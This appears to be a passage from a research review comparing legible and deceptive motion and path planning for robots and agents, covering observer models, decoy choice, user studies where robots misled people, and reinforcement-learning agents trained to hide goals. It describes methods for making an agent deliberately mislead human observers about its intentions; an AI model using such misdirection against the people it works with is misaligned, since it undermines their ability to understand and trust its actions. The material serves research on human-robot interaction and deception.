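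Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, trained a motion generator with a legibility setting that runs from −1 to 1. The bottom of the scale rewards misdirection more than ambiguity, although they call it "maximally ambiguous". They ranked the training paths by a weighted sum of the logarithm of the posterior on the true goal, with the lowest sum at the bottom. When the robot has two blocks to choose from, as in their tests, a path that suggests the wrong block scores lower than one that leaves the observer undecided.

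### More than two goals

When there are three or more candidate goals, minimizing the observer's belief in the true goal is the same as maximizing the total belief in all the others. Reversing the sign doesn't specify which of the others the observer should believe in, as a label swap does.

Suppose three bottles stand in a row, one unit apart, and the hand starts opposite the middle one, which is the true goal. Along the straight path, the observer gives each bottle a probability of one third. The straight path is also the most legible one, so the slope of the score there is zero in every direction. Reversing the sign leaves the slope at zero, so an optimizer that starts from the straight path, as usual, stays there. A label swap that names the left-hand bottle as the goal makes the optimizer move the path to the left. Once the hand is one unit to the left, the observer gives the bottles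 probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, from left to right.

Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, define separate scores for the two operations. Their illegibility score is the average of 1 − P, with early moments counting most:

Illegibility = ∫ (1 − P(G_true | path up to t)) (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

Legibility and illegibility therefore add up to one for any number of goals. A second score averages the observer's posterior on a chosen decoy, and it always equals illegibility only when there are two goals. In one of their scenes, with more than two goals and an observer who saw only part of the area, the straight path scored 0.44 for legibility and 0.13 for the decoy. The planner's path under the decoy strategy scored 0.27 for legibility and 0.31 for the decoy. On that path, the observer still gave an average probability of about 0.42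 to goals that were neither the true one nor the decoy.

Savas and colleagues avoid having to name a decoy in advance. At each step, their agent pays a penalty of

1 + P(G_true) − (the highest posterior on any other goal)

The penalty decreases when the observer doubts the true goal, and also when she settles on any single alternative. With two goals, the highest other posterior is 1 − P(G_true), so the penalty is 2P(G_true), and the agent is again minimizing her belief in the true goal.

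In the scenes with three goals, some of the people who drew paths for Dragan and colleagues had the dot suggest one wrong goal, then the other, before turning toward the true one. Reversing the sign doesn't require this sequence, but the switching formula can describe it with a schedule that switches from one decoy to the other.

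## Are people misled by motion planned this way?

The observer deceived by the path that bows left in the worked example is a formula. Dragan and colleagues ran seven studies to find out how closely real people match it. In two, people designed or performed deceptive movements; in four, they watched a robot or a dot follow deceptive paths; and the last tested repeated deception.

### Dots on a screen

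In the first study, six novices and an animator drew deceptive paths for a dot, which provided a comparison for the planner's paths. Most of the novices' exaggerated paths passed over the decoy, often after circling it, which some novices called hovering. The animator had the dot slide sideways until it was level with the decoy, head toward it, and turn away just before reaching it. He also drew a path that stayed ambiguous for most of the way, but he thought the first one would mislead observers for longer and make them more confident in their mistake.

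The participants disagreed about speed. Most wanted the dot to dart to the true goal at the end, before anyone could react. Others thought fast movement looks purposeful, so a slow dot would leave observers in doubt.

The second study by Dragan and colleagues compared four paths: a novice's circling path, the animator's path, the planner's exaggerated path and a straight line. Each of 234 people recruited online watched one clip, which stopped early, midway or late, and then said which of two goals they thought the dot was heading for and how sure they were. The straight path misled few people even at the start. Averaged over the three stopping points, each of the three deceptive paths misled significantly more people than the straight one, and midway all three worked very well.

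By the last stopping point, 65 percent of viewers of the planner's path named the true goal. The left bow in the worked example has the same weakness, because a smooth path has to start turning toward the goal early. The novice's circling path hid the goal much better at that point, even better than the animator's. A circle has no special meaning in the observer model, but viewers described the movement as hovering, just as its designer had. Viewers often identified the true goal during the opening slide of the animator's path, because they thought the dot was veering back toward it.

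Dragan and colleagues conclude that the planner does almost as well as the animator. The evidence is a little weak, because their test of whether the two paths were equivalent narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07).

The third study tested the formula's prediction that exaggeration misleads people more than switching or ambiguity does. The researchers showed each of 313 people one of the three paths, stopped at one of six points. Exaggeration misled the most people, ambiguity came second and switching last, and all the differences were significant.

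These counts favour exaggeration, though. With only two possible answers, a viewer who guesses will be right half the time, so a perfectly ambiguous path would still seem to fail with half its viewers. The study is good evidence that a path can convince people that a decoy is the goal, but weaker evidence that exaggeration hides the real goal better than ambiguity does.

Individual viewers also departed from the formula. Surprisingly many viewers of the ambiguous path were very confident that the dot was "clearly" heading for one of the goals, when it was moving straight up the middle. On the switching path, some viewers went by the latest movement. Others chose the side where the dot had spent more time, using the path's history, which the formula discards. The observer model can therefore pick the more misleading of these paths, but it is a poor guide to what a particular viewer believes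 or why.

### From a dot to an arm

In the fourth study, 120 people watched online clips of HERB's seven-joint right arm making either a deceptive or a predictable reach for one of two bottles. The deceptive reach led to far more wrong answers, and the point at which the clip stopped made no significant difference.

The viewers' comments show how the deception worked. People who chose the decoy explained that the arm's first movement "seemed like an inefficient motion if the robot were reaching for the other bottle", which is almost exactly the naive observer's inference. Several also assumed that the arm worked like a human one. A few viewers picked the true bottle from the beginning, but for mistaken reasons, such as a false idea of how the arm could swing round.

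The fifth study examined whether people deceive in the same way with their own arms. Six new participants reached for objects on a table while a motion capture system recorded them. Three exaggerated their motion toward the decoy object and changed direction just before reaching it, much as the robot had. One first lined up the hand with the decoy, as the animator's dot had done, and one relied more on the torso than the arm. Nobody tested whether these reaches fooled anyone, so the study shows only that the planner's solution resembles what half of a very small group chose to do.

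The sixth participant moved toward the decoy without exaggerating, arguing that exaggeration would make an opponent in a game suspicious. This is a good objection to a planner whose score keeps improving as the path bows out further. Viewers in the second, third and fourth studies had little reason to be suspicious, because they were guessing where something was going, with no opponent and no warning that the movement might be a trick.

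### A game against the robot

In the sixth study, 12 people faced the robot in person. The robot reached for one of two bottles, and the participant tried to work out which one and steal it first. Stealing it sooner earned a higher score. In two practice rounds, the robot reached predictably, once for each bottle. The researchers then shifted the bottles slightly, and the robot made a deceptive reach. Participants rated the robot on seven-point scales before and after that round.

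Participants rated the robot as more of an adversary and trusted it less. Both changes remained significant after a correction for testing several ratings at once, but the rise in how engaging they found the robot did not. Perceived intelligence rose by 0.75 points, which was not significant (p = 0.11), although the paper's discussion lists it among the significant increases. No comparison group played a third round in which the robot reached honestly, so some of the change in ratings could have come from playing another round.

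One participant thought the deception was intentional but trusted the robot as much as before, because it had not broken any rules. Others agreed that it had followed the rules but trusted it less, because they now knew it could trick them.

### Blaming the mechanics

Only 7 of the 12 participants thought the robot had deceived them intentionally, and they had some prompting. The researchers first asked whether the arm had seemed to be going for the other bottle, then whether that was intentional. Two others wrongly believed a programmer had designed the misleading movement by hand, though a person had chosen the objective that produced it.

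The remaining three explained the deception away. One said of the arm that "it went in that direction because it had to stretch its arm out". Someone who thinks this has noticed the detour and realized that her first guess was wrong, but she has missed that the detour was planned to cause that guess.

Her explanation is reasonable. When a reach surprises naive observers, they can start to suspect that the robot is trying to influence them, or they can revise their idea of which movements are efficient for it. The second is easy with HERB because its body is unfamiliar.

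This kind of mistake is hard to correct because the person sees nothing wrong, so she has no reason to complain or ask what the planner was optimizing. She may learn that this arm swings left before going right, but that would protect her only from the same trick. A survey of users' trust would not reliably reveal the problem either. Ratings changed less among people who thought the deception was unintentional, although they too rated the robot a stronger adversary. Dragan and colleagues rightly call that comparison very preliminary, since the groups had only seven and five people.

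They also point out that in earlier experiments with games, people tended to mistake a robot's deception for an error unless it was very obvious. *Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025) describes an obvious case. Participants bet chocolate coins on a card game while a robot shaped like a desk lamp advised them by pressing buttons. For half of the 48 participants, the robot gave correct advice for nine rounds and then a false tip in a final double-or-nothing round. The adviser and the robot dealer then turned to each other and gestured in celebration.

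Of the 24 people who received the false tip, 18 discussed the robots' intentions in interviews afterwards. Sixteen described deliberate deceit, and two described a mistake. The group also reported more negative attitudes toward robots in general than the group that received honest advice. That comparison mixes the effects of deception and losing, because the honest robot's advice led people to win. Still, the study suggests how much the cues around a deception affect whether people recognize it. A bowed reach ends with a robot holding a bottle, and nothing in the scene shows that the motion was meant to mislead.

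### Later studies with people

Few researchers have repeated these tests. For *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (2025), Esposito, Rossi and Rossi searched the literature up to early 2024 and found 16 experiments in which a robot deceived participants. Only three used paths that misled people about the robot's target. Across the 16, deception sometimes eroded trust and sometimes improved engagement or performance.

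One of the three is a live game. In *Deceptive actions to improve the attribution of rationality to playing robotic agents* (De Oliveira, Donadoni and colleagues, 2021), 78 people defended four towers against a mobile robot that tried to knock one down. A third of them faced a robot that made no feints, and most of these players won. A second group faced a robot that followed a planned feint at constant speed, and wins were evenly split between the players and the robot. Most players lost to a third version, which turned sharply and accelerated toward its real target. That version also moved slightly faster after the turn, so speed may account for some of its wins.

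Most of the players who faced feints noticed them, though nobody had told them to expect any, and they reported more fun than players who faced none. A late swerve at a tower is harder to attribute to mechanics than an indirect reach, and players of a competitive game expect tricks. De Oliveira and colleagues did not ask about trust.

Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, had a robot arm hold out a plastic cone and, in one of two handovers, dodge the person's hand with a series of tricks copied from Turkish ice cream vendors. The 90 people whose data they analysed enjoyed the teasing handover more and rated the robot as slightly more competent, but they also rated it as less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent, and felt less safe. Halving or doubling the length of the tricks made no significant difference to the ratings, and people who managed to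 take the cone felt no safer than those who didn't.

The fall in trust agrees with the result of the bottle game and comes from a much larger sample, but it may have a different cause. The arm reacted to the position of the hand and did not plan around an observer's beliefs. People could reasonably call a robot unreliable for repeatedly pulling away what it was offering.

The evidence is less encouraging for plans meant to hide goals. Sullivan, Porfirio and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Obfuscatory Planning Strategies through Human Observation*, adapted switching, ambiguity and exaggeration to whole sequences of tasks. In their study, 160 people watched videos of a simulated hospital robot making three deliveries and tried to identify all three deliveries without seeing the items. The switching plans alternated between deliveries, the ambiguous plans favoured actions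 that served several deliveries at once, and the exaggerated plans added pointless stops.

These three plans left 74, 69 and 75 percent of viewers unable to identify any delivery. A plan computed only for efficiency left 68 percent unable to do so, and none of the three differed significantly from it. Only a plan that finished each delivery before starting the next was easier to follow, with 44 percent unable to identify any. An efficient robot already mixes its deliveries together, so the deceptive strategies could add little confusion. The planner also did not choose the pointless stops by predicting what a viewer would infer, as a planner does with an exaggerated reach. Even so, the result shows why deceptive plans need to be tested against efficient ones with people watching. Sullivan and colleagues note that few planners of this kind have been tested with people.

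*Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested viewers who were on their guard. Thirty people watched agents whose goals might be harmless or dangerous and pressed a button when they became suspicious. The deceptive plans included detours to arbitrary places, and the ambiguous ones kept a dangerous goal about as likely as another. Both kinds of plan aroused more suspicion than efficient plans, but often delayed it, even when the agent came close to a dangerous goal. The viewers judged danger instead of naming a destination, so the experiment doesn't show whether they believed the agent was heading for a decoy.

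In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people controlled a robot jointly with its planner. Legible motion helped them recognize the goal the robot had inferred and reduced their effort by 27 percent, compared with 47 percent in an earlier simulation. A simulated observer may overstate the effect of a deceptive path in the same way, which is another reason for caution about the deceptive results.

The other reason is the number of goals. *Through the Clutter* (2024) compared two legible planners and found they performed about equally well in an uncluttered scene, where people seemed quite certain which object the robot would pick. People were less certain in a scene with 20 objects. Similarly, a reach that suggests one particular decoy out of two may be more ambiguous on a crowded table.

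*Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes robots with an extra reward term for influence over a person, used with either a positive or a negative sign. In an experiment with a physical robot, participants did slightly better on one measure when the sign was negative, contrary to the paper's earlier results. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including that people could move faster than the robot, that the sample was small, and that participants were tired after 160 trials in about 90 minutes.

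## Is deception the exact mirror image of legibility?

With two candidate goals, a legible planner and a deceptive planner optimize the same score with opposite signs. Their paths are less symmetrical, because both robots have to finish at the true goal. The legible robot exaggerates the movement toward that goal, which it has to make anyway, while the deceptive robot has to offset that movement before its path can suggest the other goal.

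### What each side pays

In the worked example, the hand's sideways position halfway through the reach is 0.5 + a, where a is the size of the bow. The log-odds in favour of the true bottle are twice that, or 1 + 2a. The 1 comes from the straight reach and the 2a from the bow. Suppose the planner wants the observer to be about 95 percent sure at this moment, which takes log-odds of 3 for the true bottle or −3 for the decoy:

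Sure of the true bottle: 1 + 2a = 3, so a = 1

Sure of the decoy: 1 + 2a = −3, so a = −2

A bow adds 2.47a² to the cost of the path, which is 2.47 for the legible reach and 9.87 for the deceptive one. The hand has to swing twice as far in the deceptive reach to produce the same confidence, and the added cost grows with the square of the swing, so it is four times as large. A different path shape would not close the gap. The lowest-cost path through a given midpoint is two straight pieces, which add 2a², about a fifth less for both reaches.

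The ratio depends on how sure the observer has to be. For log-odds of L, the legible bow is (L − 1)/2 and the deceptive bow is (L + 1)/2. At L = 1, which is 73 percent confidence, the straight reach is legible enough and adds no trajectory cost, while the deceptive reach adds 2.47. As L grows, the two costs become nearly proportional, so the mirror image is most accurate for highly exaggerated motion, where the observer model is least reliable.

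Dragan and colleagues remark that with two goals, deception takes more extra energy the easier it is to be legible. Moving the hand's starting point along the near edge of the table shows what they mean:

| Where the hand starts | Belief in the true bottle halfway along a straight reach | Extra cost of 95% belief in the true bottle | Extra cost of 95% belief in the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite the decoy | 0.88 | 0.62 | 15.42 |
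| Opposite the midpoint | 0.73 | 2.47 | 9.87 |
| Opposite the true bottle | 0.50 | 5.55 | 5.55 |

When the hand starts opposite the true bottle, it doesn't need to move sideways, so the straight reach gives no evidence either way and the two costs are equal. In the other rows, any evidence from the straight reach lowers the legible planner's cost and raises the deceptive planner's.

The remark does not hold for every change to the scene, though. If the hand starts opposite the midpoint and the bottles stand three units apart instead of two, the extra cost falls to 0.15 for the legible reach and to 7.56 for the deceptive one. Both fall because each unit of sideways movement now counts for more. The difference between them is still 7.40.

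A deceiver that is short of time may be unable to take a detour. Savas and colleagues used recorded traffic speeds to plan routes through Manhattan for an agent that had to arrive on time with a probability of at least 0.8. When the agent had 30 minutes, the best deceptive plan was a shortest route to the true goal, but when it had 40, it first crossed to the other side of the road network, toward the decoy.

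### Several opposites of "legible"

With three goals, "make the observer wrong" can mean different things. Suppose a planner can bring about any one of three states of belief about the true goal and two decoys, A and B:

| Belief in (true, A, B) | Belief in the true goal | Lead of the strongest decoy over the true goal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0.45, 0.45) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.37 bits |
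| (0.20, 0.80, 0) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.72 bits |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.33 | 0 | 1.58 bits |

Let each triple give the observer's belief in the true goal, in decoy A and in a second decoy. A planner that minimizes belief in the true goal prefers (0.10, 0.45, 0.45). A planner that aims at misdirection prefers (0.20, 0.80, 0), because the observer settles on A. A planner that aims at concealment prefers equal thirds, even though belief in the true goal is then higher than in the other two cases. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) measures misdirection by the decoy's lead over the true goal and concealment by entropy.

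Which of these beliefs is best for the deceiver depends on how the observer can act on it. If she can guard only one place, she guards a decoy under either lopsided belief, while equal thirds give her one chance in three of choosing correctly. If she can guard two places, she guards A and B under (0.10, 0.45, 0.45), leaving the true goal unguarded. Under (0.20, 0.80, 0) she guards A and the true goal, so the deception fails even though she is more confident in a decoy.

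Savas and colleagues found something similar with people. They showed 240 online participants part of a path in a scene with four goals and asked each for the most likely goal and the second most likely. On first guesses, their planner and the gradient method of Dragan and colleagues did not differ significantly. When they counted people as deceived only if both guesses missed the true goal, their planner was significantly more deceptive. Many people who fell for the gradient method's decoy had evidently chosen the true goal as their second guess.

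Concealment also has more than one definition. Yammanuru and colleagues score ambiguity by comparing the true goal's probability with that of each other goal, while Savas and colleagues compare the probabilities of every pair of goals. Both measures rate an equal split among the three goals as the most ambiguous. The first gives (0.10, 0.45, 0.45) and (0.20, 0.80, 0) almost the same score, 0.77 and 0.73 out of 1, but the second penalizes (0.20, 0.80, 0) more than twice as heavily.

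A legible planner faces none of these choices, because it has only one true goal to convey. Dragan and colleagues say that being able to choose a decoy gives the deceiver extra flexibility, because some decoys allow more convincing paths than others. They add that finding the best decoy quickly is an unsolved problem.

### The last deceptive point

Legible and deceptive motion also differ at arrival, which confirms what a legible robot has conveyed but refutes what a deceptive one has. Masters and Sardina observe that a fully observed path is "always ultimately truthful", because the observer sees the agent stop at its goal. A deceiver can therefore only delay the correct inference. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* that deceptive plans made for a single trip lose their effect when the observer learns from past trips.

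Masters and Sardina set out to measure how long the delay can last. Their example is a convoy taking a VIP to one of five destinations while an observer waits to send an assassin. They call a step truthful if the observer considers the true goal more likely than any other, and deceptive otherwise, so a tie counts as deceptive. The last deceptive point is the final deceptive step on the path, after which the true goal remains the most likely until the agent arrives.

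The number of steps taken is a poor measure of how late this point comes, because an agent could circle a decoy indefinitely. One path might deceive for 312 steps and leave 200 to go, while another deceives for 203 and leaves only 10. Masters and Sardina instead measure how much the remaining cost to the true goal has fallen since the start, and by this measure the second path deceives further. The same progress term serves as evidence in the observer model.

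No path can deceive all the way in, and a short calculation gives the limit. With equal priors, the observer is torn between two goals when the agent has made equal progress toward both. Consider a point on the shortest route between the true goal and a decoy, at a distance r from the true goal. Write D_true and D_decoy for the distances from the start to each goal, and D_between for the distance from one goal to the other. Equal progress means

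D_true − r = D_decoy − (D_between − r)

which gives

r = (D_between + D_true − D_decoy) / 2

Once the agent is closer to the true goal than r, the decoy can no longer seem as likely as the true goal, whatever route the agent took. With several decoys, the smallest r sets the limit. The two bottles in the worked example are two units apart and equally far from the start, so r is 1. The hand can keep the observer undecided until it is level with the bottles, but its goal is apparent over the last unit.

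The formula also shows that a decoy directly behind the true goal is a good choice. D_decoy then equals D_true + D_between and r is zero, so the observer can remain in doubt until the agent stops. If the decoy lies on the way to the true goal, r equals D_between, and the agent reveals its true goal as soon as it passes the decoy.

Masters and Sardina tested four strategies on 50 route-finding problems from video game maps, with three extra candidate goals in each. They checked the observer model's beliefs at several points before the agent came within r of the true goal:

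| Strategy | Average path cost | Paths deceptive halfway to the limit | Paths deceptive 99% of the way to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the true goal | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| Shortest path to the decoy, then to the true goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Shortest path through the furthest deceptive point | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| The same, but leaning toward the decoy where there is a choice | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
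| Cheapest path to that point with no truthful steps | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Visiting the decoy first makes the path 74 percent longer than the shortest one. The last strategy deceives the observer just as far but adds only 15 percent to the shortest path's length, by excluding every location where the true goal would seem the most likely. Its paths took roughly 700 to 1,000 times as long to compute as the other deceptive paths because the program calculated the probabilities while planning, but a planner that knows the map can calculate them in advance.

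Fifteen percent is much less than the cost of the deceptive reach in the worked example, mainly because the standard is lower: the true goal only has to avoid becoming the most likely one. In the two-bottle scene, bringing the observer to an even split at the midpoint requires a = −0.5 and has a cost of 0.62, compared with 9.87 for making her 95 percent sure of the decoy.

The observer in these tests was a program. Masters and Sardina expected people to see through the decoy-first strategy once the agent passed the decoy without stopping. As part of an experiment with 320 participants, Savas and colleagues later showed people such a path in a grid with two goals and several obstacles. That path and the one from their own planner both misled people until about halfway. The gradient method's path revealed the true goal after a quarter of the way. Because the method depends on its starting path,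 it can get stuck on the wrong side of an obstacle.

In the scene with four goals, however, the decoy-first strategy failed. Savas and colleagues set the strategy to use the decoy nearest to the true goal, and the resulting path was the same as the direct one. A decoy chosen by distance can be useless if the agent would pass it anyway.

### Buying secrecy with time

All these planners assume a naive observer. Tsitsiklis and Xu (2017), in *Delay-Predictability Tradeoffs in Reaching a Secret Goal*, assume a much stronger one, who sees every move and knows the agent's strategy, though not its goal or its random choices. The agent moves along the links of a network toward a goal that could equally well be any location. The observer may guess once, at any time up to the agent's arrival. If the agent can afford w steps on average, and d is the number of steps between the two most distant locations,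 then under the agent's best strategy the observer's chance of guessing correctly lies between

1 / (2w + 1) and 2 / (w − d)

With w = 50 and d = 10, that is between 1 and 5 percent.

The simplest case is a network in which every location connects directly to every other. The agent picks its goal and k − 1 other locations at random and visits all k in random order. Even an observer who knows the list can only guess, so her chance of identifying the goal is 1/k, and the agent reaches its goal after about k/2 steps on average. To halve her chance, the agent has to double its average travel time.

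A cleverer strategy can't avoid this relation, because an agent that arrives after w steps on average must have some moment at which it arrives with a probability of at least 1/(2w + 1). The observer can work out that moment from the strategy, wait for it, and name whatever location the agent is in.

This agent hides by making many goals plausible, since an observer who knows the strategy would see through a fixed decoy. Its goal can stay hidden even after the agent reaches it, if the agent keeps moving. Erturk and Xu (2019), in *Anonymous Stochastic Routing*, study a courier who may keep moving after the delivery, so the observer sees the whole route but still has to work out where on it the delivery happened. Her chance of getting this right is again roughly inversely proportional to the time the courier takes to reach the recipient. Arrival reveals the goal only if the observer can tell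 that the agent has arrived, as she can when a hand closes on a bottle.

Random disturbances make hiding slower. In Erturk and Xu's model, each step may land somewhere other than intended. A courier who keeps returning to a planned decoy route loses time on each correction, which multiplies the delay. If the courier instead treats the accidental detours as part of the disguise, the disturbances add only a fixed amount of time.

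Hiding a goal also conflicts with stability, which engineers usually want. A stable controller keeps shrinking the distance between where a machine is and where it should be, and an observer can extrapolate from that. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (Wang, Guralnik and Dixon, 2026) simulated an agent that had 75 seconds to cross a field about 50 metres wide while staying within a set distance of a planned route. A simulated observer kept 2,000 weighted guesses about the goal's location, its size and the arrival time, and updated them ten times a second. The agent had to keep the observer's estimate far enough from the truth, and did so by mixing movement along the route with movement toward the middle of the positions that the guesses predicted.

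When the two requirements conflicted, one version of the controller put secrecy first and the other put the route first. The secrecy-first version missed the secrecy target 7.0 percent of the time and strayed too far from the route 5.5 percent of the time. The route-first version missed the secrecy target 8.2 percent of the time and never strayed too far, so strict tracking reduced secrecy only slightly in this setting. Wang and colleagues show that a tight enough limit on straying can make the two requirements incompatible for their controller, but they have not proved that every stable controller must reveal its goal.

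Legible and deceptive planners can still share an observer model and a search procedure, but a designer has to add more for deception. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, by Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026), gives an example. Their planner repeatedly scores a few short moves ahead and picks one at random, favouring those with better scores. To switch from misdirection to ambiguity, they keep the same search but replace a reward for approaching the decoy with a penalty for being nearer to one goal than the other. In both cases, they have to choose a decoy, a weight for the deception, and a schedule for when the agent stops deceiving and heads for its true goal. A legible planner needs a limit on its exaggeration, but it doesn't need a decoy or a schedule for ending the deception.

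## Do other planning methods have one setting for revealing and hiding?

The planners described so far assume an observer who infers a goal from how efficient a movement looks. Researchers in automated planning and reinforcement learning have modeled the observer in other ways. In some of their methods, a single threshold, coefficient or reward function determines whether the agent reveals its goal or hides it. Some of these methods can hide the goal only by leaving the observer undecided, while others can also lead her to a false belief.

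### Counting the goals that remain possible

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, replace the observer's probabilities with a list of possibilities. Their observer knows which actions the agent can take and which goals it might have, but instead of seeing the actions directly, she receives an observation after each one. Different actions can produce the same observation. In a blocks task, for example, she may learn from her sensors that the robot has picked up a block from the table, but not which block. After each observation, she keeps only the states of the world that fit what she has seen so far.

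When the plan ends, the planner counts the candidate goals that hold in at least one of the remaining states. Both j-legible and k-ambiguous plans reach the true goal, but a j-legible plan leaves at most j candidates, while a k-ambiguous plan leaves at least k. Because both definitions use the same count, a plan that leaves exactly three goals is both 3-legible and 3-ambiguous. Only the final count matters, so a plan that rules out the other goals with its last action is as legible as one that does so with its first.

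One search algorithm finds both kinds of plan. It repeatedly extends whichever unfinished plan looks closest to success. To switch from one kind to the other, Kulkarni and colleagues change the test for success and the estimate of how far away it is. For an ambiguous plan the estimate is

distance to the true goal + distance to k − 1 decoys

where the first distance starts from the agent's actual state and the second from the states the observer considers possible. For a legible plan with n candidate goals it is

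distance to the true goal + distance to the j − 1 other goals that may remain − distance to the n − j goals to rule out

The minus sign makes the search favour plans that take the observer's possible states further from the goals she should rule out.

One of their examples starts with a tower of four blocks, with B on C, C on A and A on D. The true goal is A on B, and the two decoy goals are B on C and D on C. An ordinary planner needs six actions. The obfuscated plan begins with the same six, which put A on B, and then adds six more. In these, the robot picks up C and D in turn, puts each back on the table, and finally stacks C on D. An observer who sees only the type of each action, and not which blocks it involves, cannot rule out any of the three goals.

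Kulkarni and colleagues timed the planner on three standard planning tasks. The obfuscated plans had to be consistent with five goals, and the legible ones with at most three of five:

| Task | Observations per plan, obfuscated | Observations per plan, legible | Planning time, obfuscated | Planning time, legible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks-world | 9.3 | 6.9 | 32 s | 204 s |
| Storage | 7.8 | 5.3 | 38 s | 14 s |
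| Gripper | 6.9 | 6.8 | 56 s | 383 s |

Obfuscated plans were longer because they included what the researchers call "time-wasting" actions. But legible plans took longer to find in two of the three tasks, and 3 of the 15 blocks-world problems and 1 of the 10 gripper problems had no legible solution. Legibility was easier than deception for the reaching arm, but in these tasks the observer's sensors already hide much of what the agent does, and sometimes no sequence of actions can make up for that.

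The general problem is hard for both revealing and hiding. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows exponentially with the problem's size. If F yes-or-no facts describe the world, there are up to 2^F states, and the observer's list could be any set of them.

They also demonstrated both kinds of plan on a robot called Fetch, which had to add sugar to a cup while a human observer considered salt equally possible. To hide the ingredient, the robot distracts her by asking her to stir, then takes sugar from an unlabelled container. To reveal it, the robot asks her to pass the labelled sugar. The hiding plan works by limiting what she sees, whereas a bowed reach works by changing how an observer interprets a motion in full view. The demonstration did not measure what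 a person would infer.

However high k is, this method only conceals. The observer's list always includes the actual state, because the actual sequence of events fits what she saw. She may be unable to tell the true goal from the decoys, but she will never rule it out if she reasons correctly. When the observer already knows the goal, the same search can hide or reveal the agent's next steps. It hides them by finding observations that fit very different plans, and reveals them by finding observations that fit very similar ones.

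### Rewarding or penalizing information

A planner can also do without a description of what the observer sees or how she reasons. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, train an agent, Alice, who knows the goal. A second agent, Bob, will later have to work it out by watching. Alice trains alone and maximizes

expected reward + β × I(action; goal | state)

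The second term is mutual information, which measures how much, on average, seeing Alice's action in a given state reduces uncertainty about the goal. A positive β rewards actions that reveal the goal, and a negative β penalizes them. The size of β sets how much reward Alice will give up to reveal or hide it.

To calculate the information, the program compares Alice's action probabilities for the current goal with her average probabilities over all goals. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, one to the left and one to the right. If Alice always steps toward the goal, her action reveals the goal and carries one bit of information. If she steps toward it three times out of four and away from it otherwise, the action carries 0.19 bits. If she goes up whichever goal it is, the action carries none. During training, the program adds β times this quantity to the reward at every step. Alice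 therefore learns to choose revealing or unrevealing actions now and to reach places where such actions will be available later.

In the first test, Alice moved around a 5-by-5 grid with possible goals in the two top corners. With β = 0.025, Alice moved sideways first in every part of the grid, so the first step revealed the goal. With β = −0.025, Alice went up as far as possible and turned only when no other shortest path to the goal remained. Both strategies use shortest paths, so neither reduces the reward. With β = 0, Alice learned a random mixture of the two.

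Strouse and colleagues then trained Bob to reach the same goal by watching Alice. They trained five Alices for each setting and ten Bobs for each Alice, and kept the best Bob. Bob took about 30 percent longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she shared it. When Alice was indifferent (β = 0), Bob's time fell between these two, closer to his time with a cooperative Alice. Hiding therefore slowed him by less than 30 percent compared with an indifferent Alice.

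In the second test, Alice had to walk further to hide her goal. She and Bob each needed a key before entering one of two doors, and Bob started closer to the doors. Alice could take the key for the correct door, which revealed her goal, or walk further for a master key that opened both. With β at 0 or 0.25, she always took the short route, and Bob won or tied nearly every time. With β = −0.25, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, which each started from different random settings. In those runs, Bob won or tied much less than half the time. In the other half, the penalty did not produce this strategy, so reversing the sign changes what training rewards but does not guarantee that the agent will learn to hide its goal.

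Mutual information cannot fall below zero, which limits what a negative β can do. At zero, Alice's actions have the same probabilities whatever the goal is, so an observer who knows those probabilities keeps her initial beliefs about the goal. The optimizer cannot lower mutual information any further to make the observer believe in the wrong goal. A negative β can therefore conceal the goal but not misdirect this observer, whereas reversing the sign on a naive observer's posterior does produce misdirection when there are two goals.

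Mutual information is as high for a reliable feint as for an honest first step. Suppose Alice always steps left when the goal is on the right, and right when it is on the left. A naive observer would guess wrong every time, but anyone who has learned the pattern can identify the goal from the step, so the step carries a full bit. A positive β rewards the feint as much as the honest step, and a negative β penalizes it as much, so in the grid only the wasted steps make the feint worse. A positive β therefore makes the agent's behaviour informative but does not ensure that a newcomer will interpret it correctly.

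Because their measure doesn't model the observer, Strouse and colleagues point out, it sets only an upper limit on what Bob can infer. If Alice's actions carry no information about her goal, nobody can use them to guess it better than chance, but even if they carry a lot, a Bob with limited abilities may fail to extract it. The calculation also assumes that Bob can see Alice's actions. For observers who see only positions, Strouse and colleagues use the mutual information between position and goal, which requires the program to count how often Alice visits each position under each goal. In the grid, this measure led to similar behaviour.

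A system can have a negative β even if nobody meant it to be secretive. Strouse and colleagues note that an earlier method trains an agent to stay close to one common pattern of behaviour whatever its goal. Its training rule is close to theirs, but its designers used only negative values of β because they wanted skills learned for one goal to carry over to others. Strouse and colleagues suggest a link between hiding goals and transferring skills but did not investigate it.

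### Rewards that depend on a belief

In *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, Miura and Zilberstein (2021) define a model in which an agent's reward can depend on the observer's belief about the agent, as well as on the state and the action. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty, which specifies the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. They add a set of types, such as the goals the agent might have, and a rule for computing the observer's belief about the agent's type from everything the agent has done so far.

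A designer can change the agent's purpose by changing only the reward:

| Purpose | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Legibility | Minus the distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the true goal |
| Misdirection | The observer's belief in a decoy |
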